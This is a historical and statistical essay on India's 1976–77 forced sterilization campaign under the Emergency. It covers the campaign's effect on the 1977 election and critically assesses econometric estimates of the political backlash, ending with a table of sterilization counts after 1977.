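# Political backlash against forced sterilization and the lasting discrediting of family planning

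## How India came to sterilize eight million people in a year

Forced sterilization is surgery that permanently ends a person's fertility without their free consent. India's government ran one of the largest forced sterilization campaigns. Between April 1976 and March 1977, its doctors sterilized more than eight million people, most of them men and many of them poor. A large number agreed only because they could lose a salary, a plot of land or a ration card if they refused. The campaign took place during the Emergency, the period from June 1975 to March 1977 when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government ruled by decree, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her party, the Indian National Congress, lost the election that followed.

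Historians and economists have argued ever since about how the coercion affected the causes used to justify it. Part of the debate is about backlash, meaning active opposition to a policy, such as protest, flight or votes against the politicians responsible. The rest is about discrediting, a loss of trust that outlasts the policy and extends to voluntary or harmless services that people associate with it.

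### From clinics to targets

Very little of India's population-control system was new in 1976. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) traces it to 1951, when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru announced the world's first official programme to limit population growth. Demographers at Princeton had argued in the 1940s that high fertility held back economic development in poor countries, reversing the older view that development comes first and smaller families follow. By the end of the 1950s, most Indian policy makers agreed with them.

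The programme was voluntary at first. The state supported clinics that people could visit or ignore, and middle-class women volunteered to promote family planning from house to house, though people did not always listen. Sreenivas's *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* describes a volunteer named S. K. Khan who visited the village of Mahomedpur in June 1960 but could not hold a meeting because of a rumour that the visitors would give injections and stop children being born altogether. Stories of sterilization by stealth were therefore circulating fifteen years before the Emergency, which complicates any claim that the Emergency created them.

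Foreign advisers and money pushed the programme to grow. Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* traces the role of the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy that had 72 expatriate professionals in India by the mid-1960s and placed consultants inside the Health Ministry. The family planning budget rose from nearly 50 million rupees in the five-year plan that began in 1956 to 270 million in the next. Few people came to the clinics, so under the later plan staff were told to go out and find people.

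From 1966 the central government gave each state an annual target for each contraceptive method. *Indian Births* (1966), in the *Press*, reported the targets that the health minister, Sushila Nayar, gave a conference in Bangalore that June: 20 intrauterine devices (IUDs) per thousand people in cities and 10 in the countryside, plus 2.5 sterilizations per thousand of the whole population. That year the government also began paying the states 11 rupees for every IUD, 30 for a vasectomy (the sterilization of a man) and 40 for a tubectomy (the usual Indian word for tubal ligation, the sterilization of a woman). States could divide the money among the patient, the staff and the "motivator", the person who had brought the patient in, who could be anyone.

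In another, less noticed decision of 1966, the government relieved its family planning directorate of responsibility for the health of mothers and children so that field workers could concentrate on birth control. Rural health centres received more money but, Sreenivas writes, had to spend it on family planning. For many villagers the state's health service must have come to look much like a birth control service, which later affected trust in it.

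The IUD was the first great hope. Clinics inserted about 800,000 in 1965–66 and more than 2.5 million in total by July 1968. But the Population Council, the American organization that supplied the first devices, had shipped them unsterilized, with one inserter for every twenty devices. Poorly trained staff worked fast in temporary camps, and women who came back with pain or heavy bleeding often got no help. Word spread, and insertions fell sharply from 1967. Officials blamed rumours about cancer. The drive had involved some pressure but not mass compulsion, and the IUD lost public trust mainly because of side effects and careless delivery.

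In December 1970 the chief official of Ernakulam district in Kerala, S. S. Krishnakumar, organized a vasectomy camp that offered free transport, gifts and cash in a festive atmosphere. Doctors performed more than 15,000 operations in a month. A second camp the following July performed over 63,000, or 42% of Kerala's vasectomies that year, and other districts copied the model. Prakash reports that male sterilizations nationwide rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73. Then the 1973 oil crisis tightened the budget, payments shrank and the number of sterilizations fell.

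The historian Marika Vicziany, on whom Prakash relies, as do Pelras and Renk, called the programme's voluntarism a myth. Educated and better-off people usually take up a wanted technology first, before it spreads to everyone else. In India the men who had vasectomies were predominantly poor and illiterate, and their numbers rose when harvests failed. Bihar recorded 100,000 sterilizations and IUD insertions in the famine year of 1966–67 and 200,000 the year after. At the camps of the early 1970s the payment ran from 70 to 150 rupees, while most of the men earned under 100 rupees a month. A sum that a hungry labourer cannot afford to refuse is a form of pressure, though not a threat. In 1976 officials added threats to the payments.

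### The Emergency and the policy of April 1976

In June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election, which put her position as prime minister in doubt. She was also facing strikes, high prices and a mass protest movement. On 25 June she declared a state of emergency. Police arrested 676 politicians that night, and Amnesty International estimated that the government jailed 140,000 people during the emergency. With the opposition in prison and the press censored, officials who abused their power had little to fear from newspapers or parliament.

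Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, held no government post, but he published his own programme, which included family planning, toured the states and pressed their chief ministers to produce sterilizations. Many accounts attribute the campaign's severity to him. Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, gives more weight to an idea, arguing that the government saw family planning as a technocratic fix for poverty and that Indira Gandhi's promise to abolish poverty gave this view new force. The two explanations are compatible, because the idea, which was decades old and widely shared, accounts for the programme's existence, while Sanjay's influence better explains its sudden speed.

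The formal turning point came in April 1976, when the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new national policy in his *Population Policy Statement*. It aimed to cut the birth rate from 35 per thousand to 25. Singh ruled out a central law on compulsory sterilization "at least for the time being", saying that many parts of the country lacked the doctors and administrators to carry it out. States could pass their own laws if they thought the time was ripe. The central government advised them to set the limit at three children and apply it to every caste and creed.

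The central government would also freeze each state's number of seats in parliament until 2001, based on the 1971 census, so that a state would not lose representation by reducing its births. Singh promised group rewards for doctors, teachers, local councils, cooperatives and organized labour. Payments to individuals went up and were higher for those with smaller families: 150 rupees for a person with two living children, 100 with three, and 70 with four or more.

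Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to sterilize couples with three or more children, but the central government sent it back for revision and it never took effect. In 1976, officials instead forced people into sterilization through salaries, permits and quotas.

### How the pressure travelled

The drive started with the chief ministers, who risked losing office if their states fell short of the annual sterilization targets set by Delhi. Several raised their targets on their own initiative and passed the higher numbers down. Scott, in *Gender and Power*, quotes a Reuters dispatch that called the targets "something of a national game", with states and districts vying for the best score. Central officials wrote to congratulate states that had already passed their targets and urged them to continue.

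Each state decided which public employees would have a quota and what would happen to those who missed it. Under section 11 of Uttar Pradesh's *U.P. Government Servants (Special Provisions Relating to Family Planning) Rules, 1976*, every government servant periodically had to "motivate" a number of eligible people to undergo sterilization, and the state could stop the salary of anyone who failed. Teachers and health workers often had quotas, sometimes weekly ones, and in some states tax collectors and police officers had them too.

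Government employees were also targets. Haryana's finance secretary ordered that no government servant should escape the operation merely because his or her spouse had an IUD or the couple used condoms. Such couples were already avoiding pregnancy, and Scott takes the order as a sign that the operation had become an end in itself. A sweeper employed by the government in Delhi later told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo that officers had made him choose between sterilization and dismissal when he arrived for work, and that he agreed to the operation to save his job.

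An employee could also satisfy a superior with a certificate proving that he or she had motivated someone else to be sterilized, so certificates became a kind of currency. Sreenivas gives examples from Tarlo's fieldwork in one Delhi neighbourhood, where middlemen bought and sold them. A schoolteacher announced that pupils would fail their exams if their parents did not hand over certificates. Housing officials asked for one before allotting land to families whose homes the government had just demolished in slum clearances. People needed certificates for food rations, hospital treatment, and electricity and water connections, and auto-rickshaw drivers needed them to renew their licences.

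Tarlo writes that everyone was under pressure in theory, but in practice the pressure "accumulated downwards". A clerk with savings could buy a certificate, while a man who had lost his hut and had no money could get one only by being sterilized himself. Doctors could do little to check this because civil officers with quotas to fill dismissed their objections. Where a whole village refused, as Uttawar in Haryana did, armed police raided it and took men away for vasectomies.

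### The size of the campaign

The usual figure for 1976–77 is 8.3 million operations, of which about 6.2 million, or three quarters, were vasectomies. Sur (2022), in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*, gives both numbers from the health ministry's yearbooks. A slightly lower total appears in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a written answer to parliament that reproduces the state figures from the official inquiry of 1978: 8.13 million operations, against a target of 4.26 million and 2.62 million operations the year before. Its count for Karnataka stops at the end of February 1977, which accounts for some of the gap. Either way the states performed roughly 190% of what Delhi had asked for. (Some accounts say that they exceeded the target by 190%, which would mean more than twelve million.)

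Eight million people were about 1.4% of India's population at the 1971 census. In September 1976 alone, doctors performed 1.7 million sterilizations, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade.

In May 1977 the new government appointed the Shah Commission, under the retired chief justice J. C. Shah, to investigate the misdeeds of the Emergency. The commission received 9,566 complaints of compulsion and force in family planning, along with 110,701 reports of sterilizations of ineligible people. The rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and those with fewer than two children. There were 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people. Pelras and Renk cite 1,690 deaths after the operation from the commission's report, while the Ministry of Home Affairs cites 1,774 from the same report. Both figures come to around two deaths for every ten thousand operations.

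These numbers come from what complainants and officials reported to a commission that Indira Gandhi's opponents had set up, and none of them is an estimate of how many people the state coerced. A landless labourer who gave in to save his rations may well never have filed a complaint. Sreenivas, following Williams, points out that the commission also treated the programme before 1975 as voluntary and did not question the system of targets and payments. Indira Gandhi returned to office in January 1980, and her government soon withdrew the published report from circulation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt*.

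*Family planning under the emergency* (Pai Panandiker, Bishnoi and Sharma, 1978) examined the new policy in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Punjab. About 72% of the sterilized people surveyed said they had the operation because of the influence of government officials. Another 19% said they had acted on their own initiative and 9% at the urging of friends and relatives, while nobody named the money as a reason.

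Sur therefore concludes that most of the operations were involuntary. That is probably right for these four states, but "influence" can mean anything from a persuasive visit to a stopped salary, and the survey did not cover the south, where sterilization had a longer history and the campaign was milder. The respondents' silence about money is also odd, because uptake had risen and fallen with the payments for ten years. Perhaps threats had become a stronger motive than cash by 1976, or perhaps people did not want to tell an interviewer that they had been sterilized for 100 rupees.

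### Measuring the coercion

Much of the statistical evidence about the campaign's consequences depends on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places an event affected heavily with the change in places it affected less.

In a made-up example, officials in one state sterilized far more people than their target, while officials in another barely met theirs. From before the campaign to after it, the share of children who had received a vaccine fell from 40% to 38% in the first state and rose from 50% to 60% in the second. A researcher who compared the states only after the campaign would find a gap of 22 percentage points, but 10 of those points were there beforehand. Looking only at the first state would show a fall of 2 points and miss the spread of vaccination elsewhere. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second state's change from the first's (−2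 − 10 = −12), so it estimates that the campaign left the first state's vaccination rate 12 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

The estimate holds only if the first state would also have gained 10 points without the campaign, which nobody can observe. This assumption is more believable if the two states changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which researchers can check. But if a drought struck only the first state in 1977, the estimate would still attribute the drought's effects to sterilization.

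The method also needs a number for how hard each state was hit. The studies use excess sterilizations, the operations of 1976–77 beyond some baseline, and they disagree about the baseline. Pelras and Renk take the central government's target:

(operations in 1976–77 − target for 1976–77) ÷ target for 1976–77

Sur takes the previous year's total:

(operations in 1976–77 − operations in 1975–76) ÷ operations in 1975–76

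On either measure, 0 means the state matched its baseline and 1 means it performed twice as many operations. The choice of measure matters more than one might expect, as figures from the Ministry of Home Affairs show.

| | Operations 1975–76 | Target 1976–77 | Operations 1976–77 | Excess over target | Excess over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 3.27 | 2.83 |
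| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 2.74 | 7.94 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 1.09 | 5.54 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 0.91 | 2.10 |

Haryana exceeded its target by more than any other state, but its increase over 1975–76 was well below those of Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, which had done few sterilizations that year. Maharashtra looks mild on both measures, although its legislature was the one that voted for compulsion. It had already performed 611,000 operations in 1975–76, nearly double its target for that year. The Emergency was nine months old by the end of that year, so some of the 1975–76 operations may also have been coerced, and measuring only the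 increase leaves those out.

Targets have a different weakness, which is that Pelras and Renk could not find the formula Delhi used to calculate them from population, female literacy, past performance and other factors. They did show that figures from the two preceding years predict the 1976–77 targets fairly well and the number of operations actually performed less well. This suggests that nobody adjusted the targets to suit the campaign.

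A deeper problem with both measures is that they count a man who wanted a vasectomy the same as a man whom the police drove to the clinic, so a high count reflects demand as well as coercion. Pelras and Renk argue that demand was slight, citing Vicziany's evidence and the speed of the rise. There was some demand, however, since 19% told interviewers that they had acted on their own initiative. Subtracting a baseline removes some of the willing patients, but not those who came for the higher payments of 1976.

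Complaints to the Shah Commission are the best evidence that sterilizations above target indicate force. The commission received 3.08 complaints about family planning per 100,000 people in the eight states with the larger excess over target, and 0.70 in the eight with the smaller excess. Excess sterilizations therefore seem to reflect differences in force between states, but they cannot show which districts or families within a state were subjected to it.

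## The 1977 election and the part sterilization played in it

People resisted the sterilization drive well before they could vote against it. The men of Uttawar, a village of Meo Muslims in Haryana about 90 kilometres from Delhi, refused vasectomies, and state officials feared that neighbouring villages would do the same. In October 1976 officials twice cut off the village's electricity, and police opened firearms cases against villagers. The elders offered to bring men forward after the planting season, but the officials would not wait. At about three in the morning on 6 November, police surrounded the village, ordered the men out over loudspeakers and gathered about 400 of them at the bus stop. They broke into houses to look for more, and looted as they went. Buses took the men to police stations and then to makeshift clinics.

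Later accounts usually give 800 sterilizations at Uttawar. That figure deserves some doubt because it is also the usual count of eligible men living there, and it is twice the number of men at the bus stop. Police may have caught the others later, or people retelling the story may have confused the number of eligible men with the number sterilized.

Elsewhere, police shot at residents of Turkman Gate, an old and largely Muslim quarter of Delhi, in April 1976. In October they shot at people protesting against sterilization in Muzaffarnagar, a town in western Uttar Pradesh. Neither death toll is established, because newspapers could not investigate under censorship and the numbers that circulated afterwards differ widely.

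The shooting at Turkman Gate had more than one cause, since the residents were trying to stop bulldozers from demolishing their homes. In *The 1977 Parliamentary Elections in India*, Weiner (1977), an American political scientist who was in India for the vote, still listed the shooting among the stories that turned northern voters against the sterilization programme. It is hard to separate the grievances of the Emergency now if people did not separate them at the time.

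### The vote

On 18 January 1977 Indira Gandhi announced an election for mid-March. She had reasons to expect a win. The harvest had been fairly good, prices were rising more slowly than before the Emergency, and large crowds came to hear her son Sanjay. *A Powerful Vote for Freedom*, Time magazine's account of the result, reports that she had worried the previous autumn about a backlash against sterilization in the north. But when Sanjay toured Uttar Pradesh in November, the local authorities supplied the usual crowds. Weiner also thinks the government had lost any reliable way of learning what people thought of it. Besides concealing the abuses from the public, censorship had kept Gandhi from seeing how angry people were.

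After Indira Gandhi called the election, her government acted as if sterilization could lose it votes. Pelras and Renk note that the drive stopped abruptly in January. The cabinet also withdrew a proposal to penalize government employees with large families, according to a history quoted in the blog post *India, 1977*.

Indians voted between 16 and 20 March. Congress fell from 352 seats to 154, in a house that had grown slightly to 542 elected members, and its share of the vote fell from 43.7% to 34.5%. Turnout rose by about five points to 60.5%. Indira Gandhi lost her seat by some 50,000 votes, and Sanjay lost his. Morarji Desai, who led the new opposition party Janata, became India's first prime minister from outside Congress.

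Congress lost about a fifth of its vote share but more than half of its seats. The candidate with the most votes wins each Indian constituency, even without a majority, so a large party does well when its opponents split the rest of the vote. In 1977 most opposition parties stood together. The loss of seats therefore reflects their cooperation as well as a change of opinion, and the fall in vote share better measures how many voters turned away from Congress.

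The losses were concentrated in the north. The table below sets the results in six states beside the two measures of excess sterilizations.

| | Excess over target | Excess over previous year | Seats | Seats won by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haryana | 3.27 | 2.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 2.74 | 7.94 | 40 | 1 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 1.09 | 5.54 | 85 | 0 |
| Maharashtra | 0.48 | 0.36 | 48 | 20 |
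| Tamil Nadu | 0.14 | 1.10 | 39 | 14 |
| Kerala | −0.07 | 0.32 | 20 | 11 |

Congress won one of the 135 seats in Haryana, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, where the excess was largest, and 45 of the 107 in the other three states. These figures understate the contrast with the south, because allies of Congress took many of the remaining seats in Tamil Nadu. Congress won 67 of the 70 seats in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka, two other southern states.

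Seat counts cannot show whether voters in Haryana were angrier than voters in Uttar Pradesh, since Congress won no seats in either state. Vote shares are a little more informative. Weiner reports that in many constituencies of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, Congress candidates who had won 40% or more in 1971 dropped to 20% or even 15%. In Karnataka, which Congress still swept, its share fell from 71% to 57%. That 14-point loss suggests that something other than local coercion was also moving voters. It may have been other grievances or news of the drive in the north, since stories about it reached places that had seen little of it.

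Weiner explains the regional split by saying that the excesses of the Emergency never reached the south. That goes too far for Tamil Nadu, where doctors performed twice as many sterilizations as the year before and passed the state's target by 14%. The result in West Bengal is hard to explain simply. Congress won only 3 of the 42 seats there, after years of state violence against communists, quarrels inside the party and defections from it.

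### Competing explanations

Several people who watched the campaign saw sterilization as the main reason Indira Gandhi lost. Time's *The Issue that Inflamed India* (April 1977) stated that "One issue, above everything else, cost Indira Gandhi the election". The magazine's Delhi bureau chief, Lawrence Malkin, had travelled through part of the north with the candidates before the vote. He found people so frightened that the election commission's posters urged them to vote without fear. Time reported that none of the government's measures had caused more resentment than sterilization. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) cites Scott's research for an opposition slogan that punned on the prime minister's name and told voters to remove Indira and save their manhood.

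Others gave sterilization a large share of the credit, but not all. Tariq Ali wrote in *The Fall of Congress in India* that the political content of Janata's campaign came down to a demand for civil rights and attacks on forced sterilization. Weiner says that Janata's candidates ran on one issue, ending the Emergency and restoring democracy, with sterilization as a primary target in the north. Across the country, the opposition talked most often about sterilization and political arrests.

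Malkin and Weiner based their judgments on travel, rallies and election returns, and had no survey that asked voters why they had switched. The closest thing to a count is in the history quoted in *India, 1977*, which reports that more than half of election coverage mentioned abuses in family planning. That is evidence of what editors thought important once censorship had relaxed, and many of the people who had suffered most from the drive could not read a newspaper.

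The arrests also had a strong effect on the election. Most Janata candidates had spent much of the previous eighteen months in jail, which Weiner thought gave them a certain moral standing. Jayaprakash Narayan, an elderly follower of Mahatma Gandhi who had never sought office, had led the protests before the Emergency, and many villagers were shocked that the government had imprisoned him. George Fernandes, the president of the largest railway union, fought the election from a cell and won by 330,000 votes.

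Some groups had further complaints. The government had suspended the annual bonuses that factory workers regarded as part of their wages, and it had banned strikes. It had cleared tens of thousands of slum dwellings in Delhi and moved the residents miles from their work. One of Janata's largest majorities came from the Delhi constituency where many of them now lived. Opposition speakers reminded Muslims that forced sterilization and demolition had hit them particularly hard, that police had fired on people in several Muslim areas, and that the government had banned a leading Muslim organization, the Jamaat-e-Islami.

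The opposition had also united, which it had often failed to do before. Four parties formed Janata within days of the announcement because they had only a few weeks to campaign, they feared that another defeat would make authoritarian rule permanent, and Narayan had refused to take part unless they joined forces. Jagjivan Ram, a senior minister and a leader of the castes once called untouchable, then resigned from Congress and took other prominent members with him. To prevent more defections, Congress let most of its sitting members stand again, so Sanjay's followers in the Youth Congress received about 20 nominations instead of the 150 to 200 they had expected.

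The opposition's unity explains Congress's loss of seats better than its loss of votes. When opposition parties stand down for one another, they stop splitting the anti-Congress vote, but this does not in itself take voters away from Congress. Weiner makes this point about Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, where Congress's collapse was too large for the merger alone to explain. Still, a united opposition may have won over some voters who had previously stayed with Congress because no other party looked capable of governing.

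Congress lost almost everything in the north and very little in the south. Arrests and censorship applied to the whole country, so they cannot explain this difference on their own. Sterilization can explain it, because officials pushed it hardest in the north, but so can the union of the opposition. One of the four parties in Janata was a regional party of northern India, Ram's base was in Bihar, and the politicians who left with him came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Orissa. In Andhra Pradesh, the parties that made up Janata had won only 12% of the vote in 1971, so a merger there had little to build on.

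Weiner also found that urban and rural areas voted alike. Janata won all seven seats in Delhi and the rural constituencies around it. City people with newspapers probably felt the censorship more than villagers did, so an equal swing in the villages suggests a grievance that affected villagers directly. Sterilization had reached them through schoolteachers, ration shops and the police. Similarly, the sociologist D. N. Dhanagare, writing about Uttar Pradesh in 1979, reported that rural people often mentioned the vasectomy campaign, while the middle class stressed freedom of speech. He also attributed Congress's defeat to the strength of the united opposition and to weariness with Congress.

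The competing explanations may partly overlap. Weiner thought the most important source of discontent was the arbitrary power of local officials and their friends, and wrote that many communities had "little Sanjays" who used their connections to push others around. On this view, villagers were most likely to experience the Emergency through sterilization. The writer Ved Mehta, whose book *The New India* was reviewed in Time, similarly blamed both the enforced sterilizations and the behaviour of petty officials for inflaming the north. Two decades later, according to Pelras and Renk, many people still called the Emergency the time of sterilization. Asking how Congress would have done with the arrests and petty tyranny but without the vasectomies means imagining an Emergency that few northern villagers would have recognized.

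Congress made enemies among the officials who carried out the sterilization policy as well as the people who underwent it. When stories of abuse spread, Congress leaders denied them, called them exaggerated or blamed overzealous local staff. This infuriated government employees, who had faced quotas and lost pay for missing them. The head of their federation publicly rejected the charge, and many employees insisted that the politicians who had given the orders were responsible.

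### Measuring the effect on votes

Sur tries to replace such judgments with an estimate. The study covers all fifteen general elections from 1962 to 2019, with one observation for each candidate, nearly 90,000 in all.

Sur first uses a simple difference-in-differences to compare Congress candidates with all others before and after the Emergency. Sur estimates from this comparison that the Emergency lowered Congress candidates' vote share in later elections by about 4.4 percentage points and their chance of winning by 28 points. The estimate assumes that Congress and its rivals would otherwise have followed similar paths, which Sur admits is a strong assumption because Congress had been the largest party since independence. A dominant party has much more support to lose than a local independent candidate, and many dominant parties decline without having repressed their opponents.

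To get round this, Sur adds a third comparison, between states with more and fewer excess sterilizations. As an invented example, suppose that in a state with many excess sterilizations, Congress candidates fell from 45% to 30% of the vote while the average rival rose from 20% to 22%, so Congress's lead shrank by 17 points. In a state with few, Congress fell from 45% to 40% and the average rival rose from 20% to 21%, so the lead shrank by 6 points. The triple comparison would attribute the 11-point difference to the additional sterilizations. Anything that hurt Congress equally everywhere cancels out, including a general decline of dominant parties.

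On Sur's measure, one unit of excess means that a state's sterilizations doubled from the year before. In the version with the most controls, each unit lowered Congress's vote share by 0.874 points, with a standard error of 0.313. The average excess in the data was 3.38, and the headline result comes from multiplying the two:

0.874 × 3.38 ≈ 2.95 percentage points of vote share

The same calculation gives a fall of about 12 points in a Congress candidate's chance of winning.

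The estimated loss depends on which average is used. For India as a whole, sterilizations exceeded the previous year's by 2.10 times, a lower figure because states that already did many operations count for more in the national total. With that increase, the estimated loss is about 1.8 points.

The 2.95-point figure is an average over twelve elections, the first held two months after the drive stopped and the last 42 years later, so it does not show that sterilization caused a third of Congress's 9.2-point fall in 1977. Sur also estimates each election separately, using 1971 as the starting point, and the results vary widely.

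| Election | Effect on Congress vote share per unit of excess | Effect at the average excess of 3.38 | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | −2.06 | −7.0 | Yes |
| 1980 | −0.75 | −2.5 | No |
| 1984 | +0.99 | +3.3 | Yes |
| 1989 | −0.80 | −2.7 | No |
| 1991 | −1.33 | −4.5 | Yes |
| 1996 | −1.62 | −5.5 | Yes |
| 1998 | −1.33 | −4.5 | Yes |
| 1999 | −0.23 | −0.8 | No |
| 2004 | −1.75 | −5.9 | Yes |
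| 2009 | −0.44 | −1.5 | No |
| 2014 | −0.02 | −0.1 | No |
| 2019 | −1.44 | −4.9 | Yes |

The estimate for 1977 alone is about 7 points, more than twice the average. It can't be read as sterilization's share of the 9.2-point fall, because the method measures only differences between states. It misses any votes that Congress lost everywhere because people had heard about the forced vasectomies, so the estimate may be too low.

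Two other features of the estimate tend to overstate sterilization's effect instead. The estimate measures Congress's position relative to the average rival, which exaggerates the party's own loss. If Congress lost eight points and four rivals gained two each, its lead over the average rival would shrink by ten. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that was worse in the states with many sterilizations. Nobody knows how these errors balance, so the data do not show what percentage of the defeat sterilization caused.

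The later elections raise a different doubt. In 1984 Congress did better in the heavily sterilized states than the 1971 pattern would predict. Sur thinks the most likely reason is sympathy after Indira Gandhi's assassination on 31 October that year, but adds that the result needs further investigation. Congress won more than 400 seats in the election, which was held less than two months after her death. The assassination explains why Congress did well across India, but it is less clear why sympathy would have been strongest where her government had sterilized the most people.

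The effect shrinks in 1980, reverses in 1984 and grows again in the 1990s. If voters were punishing Congress from memory, it would be expected to peak in 1977 and then fade, so something else may have contributed by the 1990s. Sur lists the rise of previously marginal groups in politics as one rival explanation for the decline of dominant parties. In India, parties based on the lower castes grew strongest in the north, where the excess sterilizations had also been highest. The triple comparison cannot separate the effect of these parties' success from that of lasting resentment of the Emergency.

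Sur finds that turnout did not fall, so former Congress supporters were probably voting for other candidates rather than staying at home. The number of candidates rose after 1977, and rose more in states with a larger excess, by roughly one and a half per constituency at the average excess. Sur interprets this as a sign that the Emergency damaged the party's credibility and encouraged new parties to form. That explains a lower vote share more easily than lost seats, because a crowded field normally helps the largest party. It also cannot explain 1977, when the opposition parties won by uniting.

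### How much weight the estimate can bear

The most serious statistical problem is the small number of independent observations. The data contain some 87,000 candidates in regular elections, but the sterilization measure has only one value per state. All 85 constituencies in Uttar Pradesh have the same excess, 5.54, and all 85 rejected Congress in 1977. They are much closer to one observation than to 85 for linking sterilization to votes.

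Researchers usually deal with this by clustering the standard errors, which allows for correlation between observations in the same group. Sur clusters by constituency, which allows for a link between elections in the same constituency but treats neighbouring constituencies in the same state as independent. Clustering by state would almost certainly give larger standard errors. An increase of about 43% would be enough to make the average estimate insignificant at the usual 5% level, while the 1977 estimate would remain significant until its standard error reached nearly two and a half times its present size.

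Adjusting the errors cannot fix the problem of geography. Haryana and Uttar Pradesh both border Delhi, and Madhya Pradesh belongs to the same Hindi-speaking region. Sanjay Gandhi's influence, Janata's organization and the defections from Congress were all strongest in this part of the country. Sur's controls remove permanent differences between states, such as a long tradition of voting for Congress, but not northern developments that began during the Emergency. The absence of a trend before 1977 is only partly reassuring, because there are just two earlier elections to compare with 1971. In one of them, 1967, Congress candidates' chances of winning already differed noticeably between states that later had more sterilizations and states that had fewer.

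Sur also compares state assembly elections held shortly before and after the Emergency. Congress's vote share was 5 to 22 points lower afterwards, depending on how wide a period the comparison covers. This confirms that the party's support dropped suddenly, but the comparison captures the effects of everything that changed in those two years, including the merger of the opposition.

Haryana, where the Uttawar raid took place, is below average on Sur's measure, so a check against another measure is useful. Using the measure based on targets, Pelras and Renk similarly find that the more coercion a state had seen, the more likely its voters were to remove the party in power at later elections. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one way of counting, though it still compares whole states.

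District figures now exist and would allow comparisons within Uttar Pradesh or Haryana, removing much of the difference between north and south. Singh and Vincent, who use them to study crime, calculate how much the share of sterilized couples grew in each district in 1976–77. The increase was nearly 27-fold in the most extreme district, while the share fell in others, so state averages hide a great deal of variation.

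They also found that coercion was more intense where literacy was lower, but was not systematically related to the share of seats Congress had won in 1971. This weakens a possible objection that officials were more lenient in the party's strongholds and concentrated on places that already disliked it. According to Singh and Vincent, a 2023 version of Pelras and Renk's study uses the same district figures and documents long-run political consequences.

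The claim that the Emergency still affects people's opinion of politicians is much weaker. Sur uses a 2011–12 survey that asked roughly 40,000 households how much confidence they had in politicians to keep their promises, from 1 (a great deal) to 3 (hardly any). The average score was 2.39. Each unit of excess sterilization was associated with a score 0.022 higher, meaning less confidence. At the average excess, the difference is 0.07 points, equivalent to seven in every hundred households choosing an answer one step less confident.

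For this test Sur did cluster the errors by state, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. There is no earlier survey to show whether households in these states trusted politicians more before 1975. Sur also cautions that Congress led the central government at the time of the interviews, so people in states where the party was unpopular may simply have been describing the politicians then in power.

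### The return of 1980

Weiner warned in July 1977 that governing would strain the diverse groups inside Janata. Janata's government had two prime ministers in less than three years, and in January 1980 voters returned Indira Gandhi to power. Her party won 353 seats with about 43% of the vote, almost exactly its 1971 result. Sanjay Gandhi won the seat he had lost in 1977.

Voters punished Congress severely but briefly, and Sur's estimates fit this. In 1980 Congress still did slightly worse in the heavily sterilized states than it had in 1971, but the gap in vote share was about a third of its 1977 size and could be due to chance. The gap in its candidates' chances of winning had disappeared.

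Voters who returned Indira Gandhi to power in 1980 had not necessarily forgiven the vasectomies. Many may have thought one defeat was punishment enough, while others may have still resented Congress but preferred it to a coalition that could not hold together. The election returns would look the same in either case. The sterilization drive had also ended three years earlier, so a villager in Uttar Pradesh could vote for her without voting for another sterilization camp.

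## What happened to sterilization and contraception in India after 1977

The Janata government that took office in March 1977 gave the health ministry to Raj Narain. His lawsuit had led to the 1975 court ruling against Indira Gandhi, and he had just beaten her in her constituency. Narain ruled out compulsory sterilization, and in April the government issued a revised population policy that rejected compulsion. It also renamed the family planning programme "family welfare".

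The policy changed less than its new name suggested. *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank working paper (Gulhati 1977), found that the new version endorsed many features of the 1976 policy and kept its emphasis on stimulating demand. The 1976 policy had offered payments and group rewards, and had made 8% of central aid to each state depend on its family planning results.

Gulhati also made one of the earliest claims of lasting damage, writing that the backlash had "discredited F.P." and soured relations between government and people, which would make other social policies harder to carry out. That was a forecast, since the paper appeared five months after the election.

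### The collapse and the recovery

*Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, a compilation by India's statistics ministry (MoSPI), gives the health ministry's yearbook counts of sterilizations from 1956 to 2007–08. The table below shows selected years, in thousands of operations.

| | Vasectomies | Tubectomies | Total | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 2,613 | 509 | 3,122 | 84% |
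| 1973–74 | 403 | 539 | 942 | 43% |
| 1974–75 | 612 | 742 | 1,354 | 45% |
| 1975–76 | 1,438 | 1,231 | 2,669 | 54% |
| 1976–77 | 6,199 | 2,062 | 8,261 | 75% |
| 1977–78 | 188 | 761 | 949 | 20% |
| 1978–79 | 391 | 1,093 | 1,484 | 26% |
| 1980–81 | 439 | 1,614 | 2,053 | 21% |
| 1982–83 | 585 | 3,398 | 3,983 | 15% |
| 1986–87 | 809 | 4,234 | 5,043 | 16% |
| 1990–91 | 255 | 3,871 | 4,126 | 6% |
| 1996–97 | 72 | 3,798 | 3,870 | 2% |
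| 2007–08 | 227 | 4,792 | 5,019 | 5% |

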